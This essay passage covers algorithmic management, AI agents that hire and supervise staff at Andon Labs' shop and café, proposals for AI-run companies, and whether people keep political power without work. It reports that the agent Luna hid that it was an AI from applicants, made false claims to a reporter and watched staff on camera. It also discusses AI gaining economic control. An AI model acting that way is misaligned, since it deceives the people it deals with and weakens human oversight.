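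About 5% of the applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. The extra offers may not mean extra jobs, because if a company has a fixed number of vacancies, hiring one applicant who interviewed better means turning away another. But the better retention suggests that the AI helped match people to jobs they could tolerate, which benefits both workers and employers.

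The result is limited evidence about AI that makes hiring decisions, because here the AI only asked the questions. An applicant's relationship with the AI also differs from the packer's, because an interview lasts minutes and someone who dislikes it can apply elsewhere, at least while other employers still use human interviewers.

### When people can argue with the system

Two further studies look at what happens when people have a say in how the software that judges them works. One, a case study rather than an experiment, appeared in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026. According to *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026), Jason Thatcher and four colleagues analysed weeks of public debate in 2010 about ClueBot, a program that deleted vandalism from Wikipedia without human approval. ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits that people identified as vandalism, but it sometimes deleted honest work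 too.

Editors who objected couldn't change the bot themselves, but they could complain to the committee that had approved it, and the committee could go back to the developers. The developers refined the rules, limited what the bot could do and set up a formal way to challenge its decisions. Over time the bot made fewer mistakes.

In this case, people kept control of a machine that judged them, and the machine improved as a result. One case with no comparison can't show how much their objections contributed, since developers also fix mistakes for their own reasons. The editors also had advantages that a driver suspended by an app does not. They were volunteers, the debate was public, and Wikipedia depended on their work.

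The other study, *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), was set in ordinary firms. In a laboratory experiment, workers at three German manufacturers tried out a simulated management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed the design and agreed on versions that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

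The experiment shows that the two sides can reach an agreement, which some employers doubt. Because it recorded only what people believed, it does not show that a factory running the agreed system for a year would be as productive as its owners hoped. Aloisi and De Stefano rely on this experiment in arguing for collective bargaining, but it only partly supports their case. Milanez herself wants to see it repeated with more people, in other industries and countries. German works councils also have legal powers over monitoring technology, so the managers taking part knew they would need an agreement anyway.

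### Which harms are well established

The evidence of harm is strongest for performance monitoring, because surveys and experiments, which have different weaknesses, both link it to more stress. For most people the effect is small. It is probably larger for the few million who face every kind of monitoring and instruction at once, but nobody has separated the effect of the software on them from the effect of their jobs. The loss of predictable pay at Uber is also well documented, though only for one company in one country. Algorithmic management may also contribute to injuries at Amazon and allow companies to make low pay offers tailored to individual workers. Both possibilities are serious, and the companies could confirm or rule them out with data they already hold.

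The effects of automatic scheduling and task allocation depend much more on the employer. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite research on handheld scanners in logistics, which found that similar devices led to very different results in different countries and industries. TUAC cites Nordic evidence that workers suffer less where they have real influence over company decisions and take part in introducing the system. These findings make it hard to argue that the technology has to make work worse, but they also mean that a good result under one employer doesn't guarantee a good result under another.

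Workers gain most clearly when software helps them find work, as it did for the Philippine applicants and some of the people who work online at home. They can also gain from knowing their rota in advance. In these cases the software widened their choices or made their lives more predictable, and they could still turn to a person, a law or another platform if something went wrong.

The surveys provide little evidence about sovereignty. They cover whether people can choose the order and speed of their tasks, and the answers suggest a slight loss of discretion. They do not cover whether anyone could get a target changed, and they exclude people who lost their jobs because of a ranking and have not found another. In the AIM-WORK data, automated management is slightly more common in workplaces with a union than in those without, which is evidence against the idea that software has already displaced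 workers' organisations. But having a union does not guarantee that workers are consulted. In the OECD survey, 63% of firms said that they consulted their staff about these tools, and according to TUAC the staff they consulted were mainly managers.

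## Can AI systems employ people and hold wealth?

People run the companies that own the warehouses and apps described so far. The nearest thing to an AI employer is Luna, an AI agent at a gift shop on Union Street in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, recruited the clerks and, in August 2026, recommended firing one of them.

Andon Labs, a startup that tests whether AI agents can run real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market on 10 April 2026. According to *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave the AI agent Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna found painters and contractors, ordered the goods and set the prices. It needed staff because it could not put a candle on a shelf,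 unlock the door or stop a shoplifter.

### How Luna hired and supervised people

Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone or online call and made the offers. According to RetailWire, the interviews lasted five to fifteen minutes, Luna did most of the talking, and about half of the applicants got an offer. Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that opening with this would confuse people and put off good candidates. It had some basis for this, since a few applicants in the Philippine hiring experiment refused to talk to a machine. But people who would refuse to work for an AI system have the greatest need to know that an AI system is hiring them.

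One clerk, Felix Johnson, got $24 an hour, and two women got $22. Luna said Johnson had more experience. None of them had health benefits. Johnson told the Times that Luna checked in often over the messaging app Slack and used a kind tone.

Luna also watched the staff through the shop's security cameras, and PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that what it saw led it to tighten the rules on using phones at work. Luna falsely told a reporter that it had signed the lease and that the shop sold tea. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), treats the surveillance and the false statements as harm that had already happened.

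Luna was surprisingly bad at rotas. It scheduled nobody for opening day, and later mistakes closed the shop for three days in a row. Much simpler software already produces rotas in many workplaces.

### The first dismissal

Luna had written a staff handbook that called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that Luna, which no longer had the handbook in its memory, gave informal warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no contractual action.

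The employee had other problems with Luna's authority. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna approved a request to buy snacks with the company card, then withdrew permission, and the employee went anyway. On another occasion Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. A manager without a body can only send messages, which an employee can easily ignore if they don't expect anyone to enforce them.

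Eventually people at Andon Labs stepped in. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that they told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and later a dismissal. People at the lab reviewed the dismissal recommendation, much as California will require many employers to do from July 2027, and carried it out. Luna had said the news should come in a conversation, which left a human to deliver it. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed their first interview.

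The prompt restored the missing rule but also hinted at the answer. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other AI models and said that the most advanced ones would have reached the same conclusion, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. This suggests that an advanced model will recommend dismissal when someone raises the question. It is weaker evidence that a model would raise the question itself, which Luna did not do.

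Petersson thinks a human manager would have dismissed the employee much earlier, so the first AI boss known to have fired someone was, if anything, too lenient. He worries about later AI bosses because he thinks developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

### What the clerks say about their boss

An employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that this was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal had not upset him, since he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna couldn't make the shop profitable. Ynetnews reports that other employees called answering to an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting".

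Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI, Luna, that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still called Luna a "decent manager" because it was flexible about time off.

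These are the views of a handful of people, most of whom still worked for Andon Labs when they spoke. But the job they describe is quite unlike that of the packer who has 37 seconds for each box and cannot ignore her scanner. The clerks have plenty of discretion, mainly because Luna is not very good at its job, and they might lose that discretion under a more capable model.

### Where the money went

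By late April the shop had lost $13,000. Ynetnews reports that by September the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, which Petersson blamed on Luna's leniency and lack of business sense. A reporter for the local news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, found that sales were far below the cost of running the AI model.

The balance may understate the losses. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and one clerk working 40 hours a week at $22 an hour would cost about $19,000 over the same period. Together these come to about $56,500 before stock or decorating, yet the balance fell by only about $39,000. Either sales covered the difference or Andon Labs paid some bills from another account.

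Andon Labs has also changed the model behind Luna, which makes the record harder to interpret. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened. Reports differ on which model recommended the dismissal. Stan names Sonnet 4.6, and The Star names the more capable Opus 4.8. In December, a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed a checkout screen with the name of a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, and an unexplained figure of $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop has lost money faster since September than before, despite the better model.

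### What people did for the agent

Accounts of Luna's independence conflict. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and refers broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board". The SFGate reporter wrote that people had to rubber-stamp every decision. Andon Labs has said that its staff intervene only if Luna does something illegal or unethical, but they also intervened when Luna put up with a late employee, which was neither. Luna's own account is weak evidence because Luna also falsely claimed to have signed the lease.

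The division of work is clearer for the main steps than for the daily decisions.

| | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the brand and found contractors | Signed the lease and painted the walls |
| Money | Spent it and set prices | Supplied $100,000 and a bank account |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and made offers | Became the legal employer and guaranteed the pay |
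| Daily work | Ordered stock, planned shifts and took payments | Opened the shop, filled the shelves and served visitors |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted it, reviewed it and told the employee |

The lease shows how much Luna depended on the people behind it. Three years' rent is $270,000, almost three times Luna's budget, so a landlord who wanted to be sure of the money needed a tenant with more to draw on. The employees had the same protection, because Andon Labs still owes them their wages if Luna's account runs out of money. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's assurance, qualified with "For now", that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

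### A café, a vending machine and errands for hire

Andon Labs repeated the experiment in Stockholm in spring 2026. It signed the lease on a café and handed the business to an agent called Mona. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, read the applications, held phone interviews and made offers by itself. Mona was less good at ordering food. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, but they thought the eggs would explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

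According to a May headline listed on PYMNTS's *Andon Labs* page, business at a new café with an AI boss had "boomed" after two weeks. Such a café attracts curious people, so its early business is a poor guide to its future.

The shop and the café grew out of simpler trials with vending machines. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Later that year, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the agent running a machine in their newsroom to give away its entire stock. Anthropic concluded that its agents still needed substantial human support, even with better tools. Petersson told NBC News that the early agents kept buying goods without noticing that they were nearly bankrupt, and that Luna kept better track of how much money it had. Within about a year, agents went from stocking a machine to recruiting and directing staff, but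 they have not yet shown that they can do this profitably.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search a list of people and book them directly for errands such as collecting a parcel, taking a photograph or attending a meeting. The site's own counter showed hundreds of thousands of sign-ups within weeks.

Signing up is free and shows only how many people might be willing to do such work. Completed, paid jobs are a much better measure of whether AI agents employ people, and early on these were hard to find. A *Wired* reporter who joined in February asked for $20 an hour, then $5, and got no offers. He then applied for posted tasks, one of which offered $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic and turned out to be publicity for an AI startup. He earned nothing in two days. If 400,000 people sign up and agents post 4,000 jobs that each need one person, at least 99%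 of those people will get no work.

Even a completed job would not show who the employer was. A person may have put the money in the agent's account and told the agent to book the errand, which would make the agent more like a personal assistant than a boss.

### How much one startup's trials can show

Andon Labs has an interest in the result. *Andon Labs*, a profile by its investor Y Combinator, lists a team of eight and gives the company's aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In September 2026 the company began offering outsiders Pion, its software for running businesses with agents, so attention to Luna also advertises a product. Barmann thinks the shop has no clear purpose except marketing. The company does publish its agents' mistakes, but these can also be good publicity, as with the story about exploding eggs.

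Even without Andon Labs' commercial interest, the shop would be an awkward test. There is no human-run shop to compare it with, and a human manager might also struggle to make a profit from candles and books at that rent. Some visitors come only because an AI runs the shop. The clerks have guaranteed pay and know that reporters are watching, so they may tolerate instructions that other workers would resent, or feel freer to ignore them.

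A fairer test would give the same budget to agents and to human managers in a few dozen similar shops, and record every time a person helped. Andon Labs says it released Pion partly to allow many more experiments than it could run alone. Until someone runs such a test, the trials mainly show that agents can recruit people and get them to follow many of their instructions, as long as a company supplies the money and takes legal responsibility. The models are changing too quickly for Luna's losses to show that agents will keep failing as shopkeepers.

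### Who owns what an AI system earns

Luna's job offers created contracts with Andon Labs, because Luna cannot be a party to a contract. It has no legal personality, which is the capacity to have rights and duties of one's own, and so to own things, make contracts, sue and be sued. Newborn babies and companies have legal personality, but no major legal system gives it to AI. Andon Labs therefore owns everything in the shop and owes the rent.

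An AI system can still control wealth it does not legally own. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and an AI agent can store a key as easily as a person can. If the agent's owners had no copy of the key, they might have a good legal claim to the money but no way to get it back. But most of what a business needs, such as a lease, a bank account or insurance, requires a legal person as the other party.

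A company can supply that person. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, but the rules for limited liability companies are looser. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the program in charge of a company with no human members. This route is doubtful because many American states would dissolve a company that had no members for 90 days. Without something like it, the ownerless AI-run firms that start with 5% of all wealth in the earlier example could hardly exist in law.

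### A company for AI agents to run

In March 2026, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a new kind of company in *How to Count AIs*. They start with the problem of assigning blame rather than questions about wealth. They imagine a person who lets an AI agent speed up her home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because her router has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that network.

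One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like any company, it could own property, make contracts and go to court. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the manager could pass limited powers to other agents, such as permission to buy up to $500 of stock. The law would not treat an action as the company's without the certificate. Agents would need to register before doing anything economically important, and businesses would have to check their credentials, as banks check the identity of their customers.

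The certificate would lead investigators to a human owner, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also want the law to act on the AI systems themselves. Nearly any goal requires money and computing power, so they expect an AI manager to guard the company's assets and give powers only to agents that share its goals. Companies whose managers were careless about this would lose their assets and close. A fine would then discourage bad behaviour, whether or not the AI felt anything, because it would leave the AI with less to spend on its goals.

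That argument depends on the AI caring about what the company's money can do for it. Luna forgot its own handbook and let an employee leave the shop closed for hours, so it does not yet look after a company as carefully as the proposal requires. The paper also acknowledges that an owner whose goals differed from the AI's might take all the money out. It suggests that the owner of a profitable A-corp might instead let the AI manager spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. The AI would then have wealth in practice, although a human would still legally own it.

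This makes more serious the objection that A-corps, if they succeed, will accumulate resources, and AI systems could come to control much of the economy. The law would then have helped cause the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that AI will do more of the economy's work in any case, and the returns have to go somewhere. A government can see and tax a registered A-corp's assets, and could pay the proceeds to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. They add that such taxes might do less damage than taxes on people, because people may work less if they keep less of their pay, while an AI system may have no use for leisure. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, limit an A-corp's size until it had a good record, or require developers to train their models in different ways so that the models did not all share the same goals. Agents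 that could earn money lawfully would also have less reason to earn it in secret.

The point about taxes is the strongest part of the reply, since a government cannot tax a company it does not know about. Mowshowitz expects many people to act as fronts for AI systems, and registration would also make that riskier because they would be liable by name. The other remedies all assume that voters will still be able to impose them on companies that have become rich and useful, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Human ownership does not settle the matter either, because an A-corp's owner could be in the same position as the retired dentist.

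Luna's clerks might be worse off under this plan. Today they can claim unpaid wages from Andon Labs. If Luna ran an A-corp, the company itself could sign the lease and employ them. If that company ran out of money, the clerks could not recover unpaid wages unless the law made its owners pay.

### Laws against AI ownership

Some American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personality to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission did not take up the idea.

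Something that is not a legal person cannot own property, so these state laws rule out direct ownership without mentioning it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would explicitly forbid AI systems from owning land, bank accounts or any other property, and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. This is close to the ban that Drago and Laine recommend.

Neither kind of law would have changed much at Andon Market, where Andon Labs already owns everything and Luna has no official position. The Ohio bill would prevent an agent from holding the title of manager, but a human manager could still approve whatever the agent recommended.

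## Do people keep political power when their work is not needed?

A law like the Ohio bill can restrain AI-run firms only if voters can still make a government pass and enforce it. Drago and Laine expect voters to lose that power once rulers no longer need their work, while supporters of public wealth funds or a basic income mostly expect it to last. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the economist Carvalho (2025), adds that elites would then have reason to undo the progressive reforms of the twentieth century and no reason to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but with terrible consequences.

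No country has yet replaced its people's work with machines, so the evidence has to come from partly similar situations. Examples include governments that rely on oil revenue, groups that have votes but no jobs, and people who have already depended on a computer for their benefits.

### What oil money does to a government

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He tested whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. After controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic the country already was, he found that higher fuel exports predicted lower scores. He estimated that being as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points.

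Some of his results suggest that people's work and taxes matter. Mineral exports had a similar effect to oil, but exports of food and other crops, which need many more workers, did not. Countries that got more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, and this accounted for about a sixth of the effect of oil. However, the effect of a tax rise disappeared within two or three years. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces but did not have more soldiers.

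*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) describes a field experiment in Indonesia that supports the link with taxes. Researchers exposed some of 1,863 villagers to a treatment about taxation and others to one about a windfall. Only the taxation treatment made villagers monitor their officials more closely.

### Why a later study found no effect

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo rejected Ross's conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that oil states may differ from other countries in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil, such as their colonial history. They therefore collected data going back as far as 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. For example, they tested whether Saudi Arabia became less democratic when its oil income rose, not whether it was less democratic than a country with less oil, such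 as Portugal. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their oil income rose. Ross himself had reported in a footnote to his 2001 article that the effect of oil lost its statistical significance when he used a similar method.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and the money went to rulers. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. This held when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time, as Haber and Menaldo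 had done.

They also criticised Haber and Menaldo's study of 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Most of these countries had become more democratic over time, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence against a resource curse. But countries without oil had made much more progress over the same years, so resource wealth may still have slowed democratisation in the countries studied.

Researchers still partly disagree. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Smith and Waldner found large differences between regions and substantial evidence against a general curse. Ross suggests that high oil income over many years helps dictators, while a short boom makes little consistent difference.

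Evidence from countries whose oil production fell strengthens the case for an effect. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tracked 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years later, 33 were more democratic, though that figure alone exaggerates the effect because democracy was spreading for much of this period anyway. Compared with the trend among oil producers, the average country's democracy score had risen by about 9 points out of 100 after 15 years. Government revenue also fell, and protests for democracy became more common. Something else in the same years may have caused these changes, but the timing fits the theory well.

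The evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that since about 1980 oil money has helped existing dictatorships last. Studies conflict on whether it also weakens democracies, which is the more important question for most countries that might automate their economies.

Kuwait falls between the two. It has long had both a ruling emir and an elected parliament that could question ministers and block laws. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis lost much of their political power without a comparable loss of welfare. Most of those with jobs work for the state, and they kept their salaries and free health care.

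### Norway had a democracy before it had oil

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969. By then, as VoxEU points out, it had long been a full democracy. It also had a capable civil service and was already fairly rich, so its government was under less pressure to spend the money at once or use it to buy support.

Evidence from one country isn't enough to show that its institutions made the difference. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) provides a better test, using about 950 Brazilian municipalities. A legal formula gives coastal municipalities a share of offshore oil income based on their location, their population and the oil price. Local politicians control none of these, so the windfalls were close to random. The extra money helped mayors win re-election, particularly where local institutions were weak. Those mayors hired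 more public employees and spent more on administration and their campaigns.

This is encouraging for countries with strong courts and auditors. But even Brazil's weakest municipalities were subject to a national government and its laws, and national governments have no comparable authority above them. Guyana, which began producing oil in late 2019, may be a test at the national level. Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that the main dangers to its democracy are ethnic division and winner-take-all elections, and that oil has not transformed its politics. However, Guyana has been producing oil for only a few years, which is a short time to judge by.

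Norway's experience also doesn't settle whether people keep political power when their work is not needed, because most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay high taxes. It shows that a democracy can survive a windfall while the country still needs its people's work.

### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska is a closer match in one respect, since the state has no income tax and so gets little revenue directly from its residents' work. According to Fortune (2025), voters created its Permanent Fund in 1976, and yearly dividends began in 1982. For decades, a formula in state law set the amount of each dividend.

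In 2016, with the state short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the transfer that paid for the dividend. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) records that this reduced the payment to $1,022 per person. A state senator and two former senators sued and lost. According to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, the court reasoned that the fund's income goes through the ordinary budget, in which legislators choose the amount and the governor may veto it. The formula is still in the law, but politicians no longer follow it.

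In 2026 Alaska's government chose to pay each resident $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the first payments were due on 1 October. The state's dividend formula would have given each person about $3,800, according to the Miami Herald. For 600,000 people, the difference is roughly $1.6 billion for the year.

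Residents still benefit from the money cut from their dividends, which helps to pay for schools and keep taxes low. The Chilkat Valley News reports that the fund pays for 50–60% of the state's operations in an ordinary year. Elected politicians chose the cuts openly, and since 2020 they have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, which suggests that voters still influence them. But the dividend was promised only in an ordinary law, which did not protect it, while politicians have not spent the fund's principal, which the constitution protects. In the earlier example, Ben could lose his payment only after two votes with an election in between, but an Alaskan can lose most of the dividend in a single budget.

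Alaska's democracy also has outside support. The US constitution and federal courts protect Alaskans, who also pay federal taxes on their wages. A country that lived on AI income would have no such support unless it belonged to something like the European Union.

### Why elites shared the vote

In their influential paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote out of fear of revolution. Britain's Parliament, for instance, passed the Reform Act of 1832 after riots across the country.

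Elites could have offered money instead of the vote, but Acemoglu and Robinson thought people would not have believed the offer. Suppose a revolution would be worth £10 a year to each worker, but workers are organised enough to revolt in only one year out of ten. The elite offers each worker £10 a year permanently, but the workers expect it to stop paying whenever the danger passes, so they value the promise at about £1 a year. The vote is worth more because it lets them tax the elite every year, including the nine in which they could not revolt.

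This theory partly supports Drago and Laine. If police software and armed machines had made revolution impossible in 1832, the elite would have had less reason to share power. But the theory also explains why the vote might outlast the threat of revolution, since its purpose was to bind the elite when that threat had passed. In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that elites could not take the vote back. In later work, they let elites attempt a coup when democracy cost them more than a coup would. AI could make a coup easier, because coup leaders would have fewer soldiers to persuade. It could also make democracy cheaper for the rich, because a small tax on an enormous economy could support everyone.

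Fear of revolution cannot explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after years of petitions, and nobody expected women to overthrow the government. Most women had no paid job, though they did much unpaid work. Campaigners can therefore succeed without a threat, at least when they ask people to extend a right those people already value.

Research on protest movements gives workers a larger role. For *Who Revolts?* (2019), the political scientists Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig collected data on who took part in movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow when industrial workers or the urban middle class dominated a movement, and the link was clearer for industrial workers. These workers could stop production, often had unions, and lived close together in cities.

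Doing necessary work does not guarantee political power. Peasants grew food that everyone needed, but they were scattered and hard to organise. The middle-class result suggests that people can bring about democracy without being able to shut down a factory. However, the study includes no movement of people who had been without work for a generation, so it can't show how such a movement would fare.

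### Pensioners keep their power, but samurai did not

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can have political power without working. In the 2020 American election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. Since 2011, Britain has promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%. Governments of both main parties have kept this promise nearly every year, although it is expensive and many economists dislike it.

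The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that public pensions helped create pensioners' political power. Social Security, the American state pension, gave older people an income, free time and a shared interest to defend. They wrote to Congress when politicians threatened cuts, and poorer pensioners, who depended on the programme most, were especially active in defending it. A basic income might help everybody else gain political power in the same way.

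However, pensioners also have the support of younger voters who hope to collect a pension themselves. People on unemployment benefit get less sympathy and vote less, and politicians cut their support more readily. Voting also can't protect benefits that a state doesn't have the money to pay. Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions after 2010 because their creditors demanded it, even though pensioners could vote. A country that depended on foreign AI companies for its revenue might have as little choice about cutting benefits.

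Carvalho mentions a less fortunate group, the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan. They were hereditary warriors who received stipends from the state or their lords. In 1873 Japan introduced conscription, and peasants with modern rifles took over the fighting. Three years later the government forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for bonds, which left many of them much poorer. Some rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them.

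The samurai fit the pessimistic argument closely, because the state stopped paying them soon after it no longer needed them, and they could not vote on the decision. However, many of the ministers who abolished the stipends were also samurai, and many other samurai found work as officials, policemen or teachers. Ordinary samurai lost their position while a few members of their class ran the country. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts a similar outcome for people in general.

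### Robodebt

Automated systems have already taken money from people who depended on the state. Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and expanded in 2016. People on benefits had to report their income every two weeks, but the tax office had only yearly totals, so the scheme divided each total into 26 equal parts and compared these with what people had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and then correctly reported no income while she received benefits. The calculation spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no job. She then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If she couldn't, the government demanded that she repay benefits to which she had been entitled.

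Before the scheme, officials carried out about 20,000 such checks a year. At its height, the system started about that many in a week. A federal court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million of it. Some people were frightened into paying debts they did not owe. A public inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

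It took more than four years to stop the practice. Government lawyers had doubted in 2014 that it was legal. From 2017, tribunal members cancelled individual debts because they considered the method unlawful. The government did not appeal, which would have risked a binding ruling, and kept using the method on everyone else. Volunteers collected victims' stories online, and journalists reported them. Legal aid lawyers took Deanna Amato's case to the federal court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and gave up the calculation. A class action then won refunds. The public inquiry reported only in July 2023, after voters had elected a different government.

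### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid working parents an allowance towards childcare and checked later whether they had been entitled to it. It applied the law so strictly that a family could have to repay the whole allowance because of a small mistake. For example, a parent who had received €12,000 but could not prove that they had paid €600 of the cost themselves might have to return all €12,000.

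From 2013, software that learned from past cases scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model used nationality as a risk factor and gave higher scores to people without Dutch citizenship. The officials did not know why an application had scored high. The harsh rule did not come from the software, but the software helped determine whom the rule affected. More than 40,000 parents have since qualified as victims, and many of them lost homes, jobs or marriages.

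This also took years to correct. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began fighting for a group of parents in 2014, and the national ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017. But the highest administrative court kept accepting the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Two persistent members of parliament and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL eventually forced the government to release enough information for a parliamentary inquiry. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Two months later, the prime minister's party came first in the election, and he stayed in office.

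The victims in both countries were still contributing to the economy, but this did not protect them. Dutch parents generally had to work or study to get the allowance, and the Australian calculation went wrong mainly for people who had worked for part of the year. Lawyers, reporters and a few politicians helped the victims. Most voters were not directly affected, and in Australia the victims were less than 2% of the population. A similar mistake in a basic income would affect a majority of voters, who would probably force a correction much sooner if they still had the power to do so.

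### Where these comparisons mislead

Evidence from oil states may understate the risk that people will lose political power under AI, because even an oil state needs many workers and soldiers. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's exports and helped to bring down the Shah. His army also became unreliable as soldiers deserted. Rulers of a highly automated country might not have to fear strikes or desertions.

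They may also make it look too dangerous. Most oil dictatorships had no established democracy when oil income began, whereas the countries that lead in AI outside China already have elections, courts and a free press. AI income would also go to private companies at first, and the damage from oil appeared after rulers took control of the money. State ownership of AI companies would therefore put the income where oil income has done most harm. If companies keep the income instead, they may become strong enough to control the state. A government could reduce both problems by paying the money directly to people and then taxing part of it back, as the development scholar Todd Moss has proposed for oil. People might then watch how officials spent the taxes, as the Indonesian villagers did.

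The benefit scandals also differ from AI in ways that could make AI either worse or better for recipients. Robodebt used arithmetic that a judge could check on paper, and the government could stop using it without disrupting other services. An AI system that administered everyone's income might be harder to understand and much harder to switch off. But an AI adviser could have told a recipient within minutes that the calculation was wrong and helped her appeal. That would help people who can't afford a lawyer, provided a court or official who answers to the public still decides the appeal.

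### What to look for by 2036

The table lists evidence that would favour each side over the next decade. The most useful evidence would come from democracies where AI has taken over much of the work and taxes on wages have fallen.

| | People are losing political power | People are keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Public support | Governments cut payments while revenue grows and most voters object | Payments survive a recession and a change of government |
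| Elections and protest | Governments restrict both more than in less automated democracies | Governments that neglect people without jobs lose office |
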